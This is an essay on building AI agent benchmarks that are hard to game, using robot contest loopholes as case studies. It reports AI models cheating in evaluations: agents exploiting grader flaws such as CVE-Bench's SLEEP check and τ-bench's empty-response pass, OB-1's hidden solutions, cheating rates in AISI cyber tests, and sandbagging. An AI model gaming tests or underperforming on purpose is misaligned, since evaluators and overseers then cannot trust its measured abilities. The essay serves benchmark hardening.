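# What robot contest loopholes teach about designing AI capability tests that are hard to game

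## How robot contests and AI tests are run, and what counts as gaming them

A robot contest sets a task, publishes rules and ranks the machines by how well they perform. Engineering societies, universities and charities have run such contests since the 1970s, with tasks ranging from solving a maze to playing football. An AI benchmark does a similar job for software, using a fixed set of problems, a scoring method and a table of results. In both cases the organisers want to learn about a skill but record a score, so entrants who care about the score have a reason to look for ways to raise it without the skill. Robot builders have been doing that in front of judges and spectators for nearly fifty years, so their contests offer many useful examples to anyone designing an AI test.

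### A robot contest from start to finish

The nonprofit FIRST runs the FIRST Robotics Competition for high-school students. In its manual for the 2026 season, FIRST (2026) projected about 90,000 students in more than 3,700 teams. The season began on January 10, when teams first saw the year's game and its rules. FIRST then scheduled corrections to the manual twice a week until the events started and weekly after that. It also opened an online system where teams could ask about the wording of a rule. Meanwhile, each team designed, built and programmed its robot.

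A robot must pass inspection before it can play a qualification match. The team must bring every mechanism it plans to use, and together they may weigh at most 150 pounds (68 kg), excluding a few exempt parts. Most later hardware changes require another inspection, but code changes require one only if they significantly affect the robot's size, weight, legality or safety.

Each match has three robots on each side and lasts two minutes and forty seconds. The robots run on their own programs for the first 20 seconds, and then students drive them. In the 2026 game, robots put pieces called fuel into a raised hub, where a sensor array counts them. Robots also climb a tower, and human volunteers judge how high they get. Referees penalize a foul by giving the other side 5 or 15 points.

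Teams are ranked by their average ranking points across the qualification matches, not by match points. A win earns three ranking points and a tie one, and an alliance can earn more by passing set thresholds, such as 100 fuel at an ordinary event. Scheduling software assigns partners in these matches, so a team's rank depends on their robots as well as its own. The top eight teams then choose two partners each for the playoffs.

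### An AI benchmark in the same order

Terminal-Bench tests AI agents, which are models that act through tools instead of only answering, on command-line tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as 89 tasks, each with a written instruction, an isolated software environment, tests that check the result, and a reference solution. Together, these four parts serve the same purpose as a robot contest's rulebook and playing field.

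The entrant in an AI test is always a model inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and sets its number of attempts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls each attempt at a task a trial, the complete record of it a transcript, and the logic that scores it a grader. In one run, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) connected the model qwen3.7-plus to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, let each trial last up to five hours, ran three trials per task and averaged the scores. The researchers could then compare the average with the entries on the public leaderboard.

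A model's score also depends on the test's tasks and on the harness, the software that connects the model to them. *Benchmarks as Software* reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed the ranking of the 19 agents. Changing the harness while keeping the same model cut accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A longer time limit per task closed that gap, so the lower accuracy came from the slower harness running out of time rather than from a lack of skill in the model.

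A dangerous-capability evaluation uses much of the same setup for another purpose. It tests whether a model could do serious harm, for example in cyberattack or biology, and the results inform decisions about release and safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs such tests. In the cyber version, described in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model must break into a simulated environment and find a hidden string of characters, called the flag, while staying within a defined scope and following a set of rules. In some of these tests, AISI turns off the developer's protective filters and leaves internet access on, because a capable human attacker would have it too.

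A leaderboard mainly needs equal conditions so that comparisons are fair. AISI needs a result closer to the best the model can do, and the effort to get it is called elicitation. A football league can accept a result in which a team played below its ability, but an evaluator who concludes from a poor result that a model is harmless has made a serious error. A developer who wants a low score may even welcome that error. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging.

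### Clever, legal or crooked

The target ability is the skill that the organisers want to measure. A loophole is a gap between their written rules and their purpose that lets an entrant score without that ability. Gaming is raising or lowering a score in ways that do not reflect the target ability, whether or not anyone breaks a rule.

A surprising result is not always gaming. Anthropic recounts a case in which a model failed a test as written because it had found a better solution for the user than the test's designers had in mind. A good test ought to reward that kind of clever engineering. Legal play that bypasses the ability being tested looks similar. *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* (Anderson, Baltes and Cheng, 2011) describes the 2005 scoring of RoboCup Rescue, a contest for search robots, which gave a multiplied score for detecting the same victim with several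 kinds of sensor. A human operator could spot a victim through the robot's camera and then flag the same spot again with heat, motion and carbon dioxide detectors, so the added points rewarded extra hardware. An earlier example is a wall-following machine in the 1979 micromouse maze race.

Cheating breaks a stated rule. For example, an agent called OB-1 entered in Terminal-Bench carried encrypted solutions to the tasks inside its program file, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update*. The organisers removed the agent, and its makers apologised.

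Whether a technique counts as good engineering or as bypassing the test depends on what the organisers wanted, and they don't always know. In RoboCup's small-size football league, teams fitted their robots with devices that shoot the ball at great speed and bars that hold it against the robot in any direction. These devices are impressive engineering, but Anderson and colleagues count them against the contest because they spare a team the harder work of making its robots play intelligently. Organisers can also make a trick illegal by naming it in the rules. FIRST requires a team to build its own major mechanisms, and its manual lists it as an exploit when a team accepts a mostly complete mechanism from another team and adds a small piece.

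AI evaluators define "cheating" in two ways, which causes some confusion. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which Hamin and Edelman wrote for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, counts any case where a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how it was implemented. On the accompanying background page, NIST states that the evaluator's intent decides what counts, not whether the model broke or understood a rule. AISI's definition depends instead on the task's scope and rules. For example, a model might crash a server with a flood of traffic when the task was to exploit a particular vulnerability. CAISI calls such successes cheating and found them in at least 4.8% of its logs on one internal benchmark, but under AISI's definition an evaluator would first have to check the task's scope. CAISI's definition is better for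 judging whether a score is meaningful, though deciding whom to punish also requires considering the rules. "Gaming" covers both meanings, and "cheating" is best kept for broken rules.

### Specification gaming

AI researchers call exploiting this gap "specification gaming". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples, drawing on older lists. Most come from reinforcement learning, which trains a program by giving it numerical reward, so the reward formula takes the place of the rulebook.

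In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking. In a boat-racing game, the designers added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course to encourage progress toward the finish, but the program learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

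Krakovna and colleagues point out that these are successes from the standpoint of algorithm design, because the program found a novel way to satisfy the formula exactly as written. They place the flipped block on a spectrum with Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled experts and helped win a game against Lee Sedol. They concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart, so the distinction depends on what the designer intended. They also argue that a slightly wrong specification gets more dangerous as the optimiser improves, since a weak algorithm may never find the odd solution that a strong one finds. A benchmark that passes every check with today's models can therefore still fail when stronger models take it.

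### Who does the gaming

When a robot contest is gamed, the builders do it, mostly before the match starts, since the robot itself doesn't understand the rules. More parties could be responsible when an AI test is gamed.

In AI testing, the model's developer is the closest match to a robot builder. *The Leaderboard Illusion (2025)* found that Meta tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. Developers with that kind of access could choose which scores to publish.

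The model can also game a test during the run without being told to. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating attempted it some of the time in its cyber tests. Whether stronger models cheat more is unsettled. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and attributes the differences between models largely to how each developer trains them. NIST cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who made impossible versions of common benchmarks, which a model could pass only by cheating, and found higher cheating rates among more capable models. Impossible tasks may bring out a tendency to cheat that ordinary tasks hide.

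Terminal-Bench's penalty for gaming the test depends on whether the model or the developer did it. A trial scores zero if the model exploits a loophole, but the whole submission is removed if the developer submitting it alters the benchmark or gives the agent task-specific information.

The evaluator may also have a stake in the result. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded it, and that this became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 25% when earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions outside a holdout set. This access doesn't show that OpenAI misused the problems, but outsiders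 had no way to check. Epoch AI's remedy was to prepare 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. It now states the funding and the exclusive access next to the results.

### Can a contest measure anything?

Anderson and colleagues defend contests by pointing first to AI before the 1990s, when researchers based large theories on small results from contrived laboratory settings. A contest gives everyone the same problem in a place no one fully controls, and the system must work by a set date. Failures are also public, whereas a researcher who fails in the laboratory can leave the result out of the paper.

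They complain that the rules needed for fairness undo part of this. A camera on the foot or bigger feet would make football easier for a humanoid robot, so the rules must cover both, and teams then look for whatever the rules omit. The result is a machine built for a very specific set of rules, which is not far from the contrived laboratory the contest was supposed to replace. Teams that have invested in such machines also help write the next year's rules. Anderson and colleagues help to organise HuroCup, a humanoid contest that addresses the problem by testing each robot on a wide range of tasks. In 2009 a single robot had to enter eight events, including a sprint, weight lifting, basketball and a climbing wall, and its scores were added up. A heavy throwing motor helps in basketball but hurts in the running events, so teams have rarely tried one. This is the organisers' account of their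 own contest, without a controlled comparison, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the particular trick.

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that competitions are the most rigorous way to test generative AI. Nearly all of them work or worked at Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They say people want to know how a generative model handles tasks it has not seen before. Because such models train on enormous amounts of text, the main threat to a test is leakage, any route by which the model gets information it should not have. They would therefore treat a test as leaked from the moment anyone posts it online or sends it over a network. A competition avoids this by giving all entrants a new task at the same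 time. In one Kaggle contest, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before any laboratory had determined them, so there were no answers to leak. The organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings.

The drawback is that nobody can repeat the test later under the same conditions. Sculley and colleagues accept this because they would give up reproducibility before robustness. But their own list of accidents shows that contests can leak answers. In a contest to detect alien radio signals, the organisers had processed the files in order of the correct answer, and competitors read the answer off the timestamps. Sculley and colleagues reply that thousands of competitors will expose a leak quickly. That may be true, but their list can include only the leaks that somebody reported.

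Stone (2003), in *Multiagent Competitions and Research*, is more cautious about what a result proves. He warns that team A beating team B does not prove A's techniques are better, because the teams differ in many ways at once. Stone had organised and won contests in RoboCup and in a trading competition for software agents, but he never offered his victories as evidence for his methods and ran controlled experiments instead. He also lists hazards of competitions, including an obsession with winning, solutions that work only in the contest's own domain, and rules so tight that they discourage new ideas. He prefers a general clause about the spirit of the competition to such tight rules. He still judges that the benefits to research outweigh the hazards.

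Stone's objection matters when a leaderboard credits the model alone, and the 29.9-point swing from a change of harness is the error he described. The objection matters less to someone choosing between two finished products, because they will use the whole system.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An inspector can weigh a robot, measure it and make the team remove a part. Software is harder to inspect. OB-1's solutions were encrypted in its program file, where a casual look would not have revealed them. Robot contests have a smaller version of this problem, as FIRST's exemption for revised code shows, but their code still has to act through a machine that has passed inspection.

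The larger difference is that an AI agent gets many more tries than a robot team. A team has one season, a few events and a machine that may break if a trick goes wrong. An agent can repeat a task for as long as it has computing time, and it can look for loopholes during the test. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five Terminal-Bench-style benchmarks and found that leading models could hack 323 of them, or 16%, given only the task description. The rarity of loopholes in robot contests is therefore a poor guide to how common they will be in benchmarks. The contests are more useful for showing what kinds of loophole arise and what happens when organisers try to close them.

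Software tests are easier to police than robot matches in one respect, because a transcript can record every command an agent issued, and no referee at a robot match has such a record. Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for each passing trial and uses an AI judge to review it. AISI similarly uses an automated monitor and manual review, though it warns that the monitor may miss some attempts. Asking the models is less useful. When AISI questioned models about their own attempts to cheat, they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time.

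## Simple strategies that score without the tested skill

A shortcut strategy is a simple method that scores well on one task but would fail where the target ability is needed. It usually breaks no rule, so inspectors and referees have no grounds to object. The wall-following mouse of 1979 is a well-documented early case because the magazine that ran the contest published the distances and times.

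### The maze race of 1979

IEEE Spectrum announced its Amazing Micro-Mouse Maze Contest in May 1977 and received more than 6,000 entries. The magazine's *The amazing micromice* (1979) gives the aim as a self-contained "thinking mouse" that could solve a maze and avoid its earlier mistakes on later runs. Each mouse had three runs, so one with a memory could explore on the first two and take the best route on the third, as Arthur Robinson explained in *Science* in 1978 (reprinted in Robots and Systems' *Micromouse*, 2014). But the $1,000 prize was for speed, and a loophole in the rules let "nonintelligent" machines enter too.

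The first of the time trials, held in California in June 1978, went as the organisers hoped. A learning mouse built by engineers at Battelle Northwest Laboratories finished in 51.4 seconds. The only other finisher followed the left wall and took 4 minutes 32.5 seconds. Sandra and Stephen Allen, who were trying to build a contest mouse, explained the difference in the computing magazine Byte (1979). Contest mazes tended to have a short direct path with many dead-end branches, and a wall follower has to drive in and out of the dead ends. It also takes the same path every time, so it gains almost nothing from its second and third runs.

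This protection worked only while wall followers were slow. At the third trial, a team from Hewlett-Packard entered Harvey Wallbanger, which followed the right wall, had no electronic intelligence and finished in 41 seconds on its first run. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The battle of the wall huggers* (1979), the Battelle team then decided to build a wall follower too, although they already had the smartest mouse in the contest. Their wall follower, Moonlight Flash, had a small microprocessor and forward sensors that let it round corners without slowing down or touching the walls.

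Fifteen mice ran in the New York finals in June 1979, and six solved the maze. The shortest path was 8 m long, compared with 15.83 m for a mouse following the right wall and 30.05 m for one following the left. Moonlight Flash took 30.04, 30.62 and 29.78 seconds on its three runs, so it learned essentially nothing between them. Battelle's learning mouse, Moonlight Express, mapped the maze on its first run and took the shortest path on the other two. The only exact time for it, 31.16 seconds, comes from an unreviewed Wikipedia draft, *Moonlight Special Micromouse*, but is plausible because *New Scientist* reported in 1979 that the mouse had improved from 100 seconds to just over 30.

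| Mouse and route | Distance | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight Flash, right wall, first run | 15.83 m | 30.04 s | 0.53 m/s |
| Moonlight Express, shortest path, third run | 8 m | 31.16 s | 0.26 m/s |
| Moonlight Flash, left wall (calculated) | 30.05 m | about 57 s | 0.53 m/s |

The learning mouse drove half as far and still finished about a second later. It averaged half its top speed of 0.52 m/s, presumably because it lost time in the turns.

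The last row of the table shows how much the wall follower's result depended on luck. In a mirror image of the same maze, following the right wall would have been the longer route, and Moonlight Flash would have needed about 57 seconds at the same average speed. IEEE Spectrum reports that the choice of side was arbitrary and that all the wall followers at the finals happened to follow the right wall.

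A mirrored maze would have changed the winner under one reported prize rule but not the other. The Allens wrote that the shortest logged time won, in which case Moonlight Express would have won the mirrored race by about 26 seconds. The Wikipedia draft says the prize was for the fastest first run, and Spectrum's report also gives first-run times when it names Moonlight Flash the winner, even though that mouse was faster on its third run. Under a first-run rule, Moonlight Flash would have beaten Moonlight Express in either maze, by between 57 and about 100 seconds. Learning could not have helped any mouse win under that rule, because a mouse has nothing to remember on its first run.

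*New Scientist* also reported that the judges had ruled the wall follower ineligible for the $1,000, but *Spectrum* reported that Moonlight Flash won the money. *Spectrum*'s account is better evidence because the magazine ran the contest and published its report three months later.

The organisers gave a separate prize for the smartest mouse, which went to Moonlight Express. The runner-up for that prize, Mushka, was a wall follower. Roger Allan reported in Spectrum that it bumped along the right wall using a simple logic circuit and about $50 of parts. Its builders had planned to include a microprocessor and a learning program but ran out of time.

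### Why wall following works, and how to stop it

A wall follower always keeps one "hand" on a wall. The entrance and exit of the 1979 maze were gaps in the outer wall, which split it into two pieces. Any inner wall attached to a piece is effectively part of it, because the hand can slide from one to the other. A mouse that enters with its right hand on the right-hand piece therefore follows that piece, in and out of every dead end, until it reaches the exit. This could fail only if inner walls joined the two pieces, but those walls would block every route from the entrance to the exit, so the maze would have no solution.

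The argument holds only if the exit is on the outer wall. John Billingsley of Portsmouth Polytechnic, who organised the first European contest in 1980, moved the goal to the centre. Caplinger (1980) explains in *On Micromice and the First European Micromouse Competition* that a mouse could drive all the way round the centre and back to its starting point, a circular route he calls a moat.

A five-by-five grid with an unbroken wall around the outside shows the effect. The 16 cells along the edge form a corridor. A second wall encloses the nine cells in the middle and has one gap, halfway along its top side. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner, and the goal is the centre cell.

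With its left hand on the outer wall, the mouse drives up the left side and along the top, passing the gap on its right, then down the right side and along the bottom to where it started. With its right hand on the wall, it makes the same circuit in the other direction. The inner wall doesn't touch the outer one, so the mouse will circle until its battery runs out. A mouse that leaves the wall and turns in at the gap reaches the goal in eight moves. A mouse that started with its hand on the inner wall would also find the gap.

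According to the Wikipedia draft, the American mazes had entrances and exits at undisclosed points, so a learning mouse needed a general search method. In the new European maze, the goal was known to be in the centre, so a simple preference for turning toward the centre became useful.

### One finisher in London

The London finals in September 1980 attracted about 100 entries, but only nine mice arrived, according to *History* by UKMARS, the British micromouse society. Each mouse could spend 30 minutes in the maze: ten for a first run, ten for learning and ten for timed runs. Only Sterling Mouse reached the centre, and it did so once. It took 3 minutes 49 seconds and received a two-minute penalty because its handler had touched it. Caplinger calls it both the most primitive and the most successful mouse there. It felt for walls with strips of brass and used the centre-seeking method, which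 sometimes sent it spiralling outward instead.

A test so hard that nearly everyone scores zero can't separate the entrants. This is called a floor effect. The Swiss mouse moved sideways on specially built wheels and got confused by a taped seam in the floor. No one could tell from the times recorded in London whether it was better than a mouse whose wheels skidded on an unfamiliar surface.

The London contest didn't measure maze learning either. Phil Yeardley, who built one of the mice out of Lego, told *New Scientist* that "anybody can write a maze-solving algorithm in a day." A member of the Finnish team said the biggest problem was steering. Earlier, at the first American trial, four of the six mice had failed because they could not make a right-angle turn after hitting a wall. Art Boland, one of Moonlight Flash's designers, said his team had not tried any learning program until their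 control software was good enough. A wall follower can manage with poor steering because the wall keeps it on course. When Billingsley removed that shortcut, most builders lost the only method they could get to work.

He dealt with the floor effect the next year. Under his 1981 rules, which Robots and Systems' *Micromouse* (2011) reprints, judges were to assess a mouse that never finished on how far it got, how purposeful its movements looked and how well it controlled itself. A mouse could also make as many runs as it could fit into 15 minutes. Eight of the 13 mice in the Paris final reached the centre. The new rules can't fully explain this result, because another year of building must also have helped.

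IEEE Region 1's *Micromouse Competition Rules* (2020) still require the mouse to travel from a corner of the maze to the centre. APEC (2026), a power electronics conference, published results for its own contest in which a mouse called Koguma-chan took 32.1 seconds on its first run and 6.5 on its second. Some of that gain may come from faster driving as well as a better route, but Moonlight Flash never improved that much. The redesign eventually produced a contest that rewards what Spectrum had asked for in 1977, although the machines first had to become good enough to solve the new maze.

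### Winning with hardly any sensors

The same problem turned up in student contests a generation later. In *Designing Robot Competitions That Promote AI Solutions*, Croxell, Mead and Weinberg (2006) complained that the winners mostly used open-loop control, which means running a fixed sequence of actions with little or no sensor feedback. The three had entered two contests and helped run others at their university, Southern Illinois University Edwardsville.

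In the Beyond Botball 2006 contest, robots had to clear an arena of foam balls and rescue two dolls. Croxell and colleagues built a robot with a camera, range finders and a jointed arm that could throw balls onto the opponent's side, and it chose its behaviours to suit each opponent. The winning team used three robots that did not communicate. Each was built for one job and had only touch switches as sensors. Because the walls never moved, each robot could navigate by driving forward until it hit a wall, turning about 90 degrees, driving into the next wall to straighten itself, and repeating.

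The second contest was a regional IEEE competition, set in a model warehouse. Cans of four colours stood in four rooms, and robots had to carry each can to the room for its colour. The Edwardsville robot located a can with sonar, checked it with a camera and then reached for it with its arm. The leading robots used a wide claw fixed to the front to sweep up whatever was in the area, and only then checked its colour. Croxell and colleagues say the winner was simply the robot with the fastest claw and motors.

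In Robo Pong, a 2003 university contest, robots had to get ping-pong balls over a ridge to the opponent's side. The organisers had tried hard to encourage sensor use, but flinging balls over the ridge at random and letting them roll down the other side worked better. By the elimination rounds, nearly every team had rebuilt its robot to do that. The organisers made the next year's arena more complex, but the two finalists were still almost identical machines that relied on everything being in a known position.

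These are the recollections of people who lost to the machines they describe, and they cover only four contests. "Open-loop" is a loose label for some of the winners, since the warehouse robots used between five and twelve light sensors to follow lines on the floor, though they didn't need to search or plan. Croxell and colleagues admit that their own kind of design was quite possibly overkill for such arenas. Leaving out the camera is a good engineering decision if nothing in the arena changes, so the mistake is in the task the organisers set.

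Their remedies aim to make a fixed plan fail. Organisers can withhold the arena's dimensions, as a contest called RoboFest did, or place the objects at random. They can also make the course so long that a robot counting wheel turns will lose track of its position. They should allow more time, because sensing and planning are slow, and teams that tried complex sensing often failed to finish. One proposed example is a class project in which a robot has 15 minutes to search a model of an earthquake-damaged warehouse, avoid unknown obstacles and mark the victims on a map.

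They report no contest that tried the whole package, and their own warehouse case shows that random placement isn't enough by itself. The cans were in random rooms, but each can always stood inside a marked circle, so a wide claw could collect it without a search. Randomness has to affect something the shortcut depends on, as the moat did in the maze. Extra time has a drawback, since it also gives more tries to a robot that acts blindly.

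### Running a useless agent on purpose

Spectrum's organisers could have tested a wall follower in their maze before the finals. Benchmark makers can easily run a similar check with an agent that does nothing, picks actions at random or always gives the same answer. Such an agent is called a trivial baseline, and any points it earns can be earned without the target ability.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent can pass some tasks in τ-bench by doing nothing. The benchmark tests whether an agent can serve customers while following a company's rules, and some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the rules and refuse. The grader checks that the booking database is unchanged at the end. An agent that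 returns an empty response also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes. These tasks made up 38% of the airline set, so the do-nothing agent scored 38%, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%.

The 38-point baseline is the most that an agent could have gained without skill. An agent's actual gain may be smaller, because a good agent may pass the same tasks by reading the rules and refusing. The baseline also depends on the choice of tasks. In τ-bench's retail set, Zhu and colleagues put the share of such tasks at 6%, while *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run satisfied 5 of 115 tasks, or about 4%. That audit replayed old runs through the official grader without calling a model. The grader correctly failed a run after the researchers had corrupted a single database entry. The empty run passed those 5 tasks because their correct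 outcome was no change.

Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two kinds of validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. One item on the checklist is whether the makers published the scores of trivial agents. The makers of SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, WebArena and τ-bench had not.

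Besides doing nothing, other simple strategies worth trying are outputting everything available and always giving the same answer. In some τ-bench tasks, the agent has to provide a piece of information, and the grader only checks that the right text appears somewhere in the reply. An agent that dumps the whole database into its reply passes these tasks. A constant answer can also pass a test. ReLU, a common operation in AI programs, replaces every negative number with zero, so if a test uses only negative numbers, a program that always returns zero gets everything right.

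Constant answers can also produce a respectable score on a safety test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) applies this check to R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether an agent's behaviour was safe or unsafe. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe cases that it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

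A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share p of cases that really are unsafe, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). If half the cases are unsafe, the program scores 0.67 without reading any of them. According to the audit, F1 alone doesn't show that a model can tell safe cases from unsafe ones.

The baseline is most useful before a benchmark's release, when its makers can still change it. *CogArena* (2026) puts AI agents through interactive psychology experiments. Its makers also tested a script that pressed random valid keys. The script passed some of the behavioural measures too easily, so they tightened two of these, dropped one and replaced another. In 100 runs on the revised version, the script's pass rate was below 50% on every measure. Its average composite score was still 31.31, partly because it gets full marks for reaching the end of each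 experiment. A score of 40 on the benchmark is therefore less than 9 points above the score for pressing random keys.

Shortcuts can also inflate scores on dangerous-capability evaluations, making models look more dangerous than they are. CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can break into web applications through known vulnerabilities. In one kind of attack, the intruder tells the database to pause if a guess about its contents is true, then learns from the delay whether the guess was right. The grader looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database log, so agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw overstated performance by 32.5 percentage points.

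### Why random guessing is too weak a check

A random mouse would have been a poor check on Spectrum's maze. The Allens considered a mouse that chose its path by chance at each junction, and warned that it might wander until time ran out or leave by the entrance. Organisers who tried only that mouse would have concluded that their maze was sound. The wall follower also lacked the tested skill, but it used a system that suited the maze. Benchmark makers therefore need to try not only random choice but also the best method they can think of that lacks the target ability.

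ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks meant to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, but brute force won its first competition, in 2020. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that this approach dominated for the next three years.

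The foundation designed the third version with such methods in mind. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. Before accepting a game, the foundation ran random players on it for up to 50,000 steps, and then for up to 1,000,000, to check that nobody could beat a level beyond the first by luck. It also designed the scoring to penalize blind search. *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent on the public games, reports that the score compares the agent's number of actions on each level with a human's, with a quadratic penalty for using more. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human therefore keeps about a quarter of the credit.

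The penalty matters because systematic search needs no understanding of a game. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an agent that records every state it has seen and goes to the nearest one with an untried action, and compares it with a random player and an agent built on a leading language model. Given enough moves, such an agent can finish levels that a random player never would, but the new scoring penalizes every wrong move. The foundation doesn't count reasoning or tool calls as actions, so an agent can still search without penalty inside its own model of the game. That seems fair, since it has to work out the rules to build that model.

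Some shortcuts take skill, so no trivial baseline will find them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports a hand check of 53 runs on Frontier Science, a set of science questions. The agent had copied the answer from a source in 38 of them and worked it out in only 12. An agent that does nothing would have scored zero, which would have made the test look sound. The researchers chose these runs to check an automatic detector, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. The detector missed nine of the 38. Finding this kind of shortcut requires someone to read what successful agents did.

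### The price of closing the shortcut

ARC-AGI-3 began with a floor effect as severe as the one at the London contest. When the foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI systems scored below 1%. Scores that low make it hard to tell which system is better. But the foundation knew the games were fair because people had solved them, whereas nobody in London had seen a mouse complete the maze without help. If capable people also score zero, the test may be flawed.

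Low scores can rise within a few years. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that the top competition score on the hidden tasks of its first benchmark rose from about 20% in 2020 to 53.5% in 2024. Organisers who expect similar progress can accept very low scores for a while, but they cannot learn much from the test in the meantime. If nobody can pass it yet, they also have no successful runs to check for shortcuts.

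A test can give weak entrants some credit by including easy steps that count for little. The first level of each ARC-AGI-3 game is a tutorial, and the foundation accepts that a random player may occasionally beat it. Later levels carry more weight, so a lucky win on the first adds little to the score. Billingsley's judges did something similar when they gave credit for the distance a mouse covered, although they had to rely on their own impressions.

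Another way is to check more of what the agent does, which takes labour. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents handle errands across simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. To pass, an agent must leave the right data behind and, where the task calls for it, give the user a correct final message and follow any instructions about how to work. This closes the gap that let a silent agent pass τ-bench, because a silent agent fails any task that requires a message. In the paper's self-assessment, the benchmark meets 28 of the 33 checklist items that apply to it. The best combination of model and harness succeeds 70.0% of the time, so there is no floor effect.

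About 300 people wrote the tasks and about 60 more checked them. The writers had to show that each task could be solved, guiding an agent through it if necessary, and that a randomly chosen reference model failed without guidance. The second requirement keeps out tasks that are too easy, but it also selects for the reference models' particular weaknesses, which may make them look worse than models the writers never tried.

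## What counts as one entrant: category bonuses, human help and machines built for one test

Before organisers can rank entrants, they have to decide what counts as one. A robot may come with a driver, spare parts or an extra weight allowance, and an AI model comes with a harness that someone wrote for it. Organisers usually sort entrants into categories to handle these differences, and they often favour a category they want to see more of. But any machine that meets the category's definition gets the advantage, so builders look for the easiest way to meet it.

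### The walking bonus

Robot combat shows used to let walking robots weigh more than wheeled ones. According to the fan-edited Robot Wars Wiki, the British show Robot Wars did this to encourage unusual designs and to make up for the weight of the legs. The American show BattleBots had a similar rule. Its March 2001 rules allowed a heavyweight to weigh up to 210.9 pounds with wheels and 315.9 pounds without them, about 50% more (BattleBots, 2001).

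BattleBots counted a robot as wheeled if its movement had a "direct, continuous, linear relationship" with the turning of a motor. It conceded that walking was harder to define, but it would always accept a robot as a walker if it used only linear actuators, which push and pull in a straight line, or combined them with motors that swung back and forth. It ruled out continuous rotation because a builder could otherwise push spokes through a wheel and call them legs. The remaining case was walkers with cams, which are off-centre discs that turn a motor's steady rotation into a repeated push. BattleBots asked their builders to get approval in advance.

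Son of Whyachi, which fought in Season 3.0 in 2001, was a shuffler, a robot that moves on cam-driven feet. The feet are offset so that some can carry the robot while others move forward, and the motors can keep turning in one direction. According to the BattleBots Wiki, shufflers then had the same weight allowance as other walkers, and Son of Whyachi weighed 315 pounds. Its weapon, a spinning three-armed cage with a hammer on each arm, weighed 120 pounds. That left 195 pounds for the rest of the machine, while a wheeled heavyweight with the same weapon would have had about 91. Son of Whyachi won all seven of its fights and the heavyweight title.

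For the next season, BattleBots denied the bonus to drive systems with "crankshafts, rotary camshafts, or non-reversing rotary electric actuators", as quoted by the BattleBots Wiki. Son of Whyachi moved up to the superheavyweights and lost its first fight in 39 seconds. The team had modified the robot and left it out of balance, so the loss doesn't show that it had depended on the bonus. The Season 5.0 version is better evidence, because it had wheels and the team had to remove one of the weapon's three motors to meet the weight limit.

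Son of Whyachi broke no rule, though BattleBots' original definition might have kept it out. If a motor turns steadily and the robot advances steadily, the relationship between the two motions is close to the one BattleBots used to define a wheel. The weakness was the exception for cams, because the rules had no written test for deciding which cams to approve.

### Defining the mechanism or the movement

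A list of forbidden parts is easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to open the robot and look. But it can exclude machines that the organisers would have liked. Buzzcut, an eight-legged featherweight that used crankshafts to row itself along, won a match at the 1997 Robot Wars championship. The Robot Wars Wiki classes it as a traditional walker, yet it would not have qualified for the bonus under the later BattleBots wording. A list also doesn't rule out the next simple mechanism, which nobody has thought to add.

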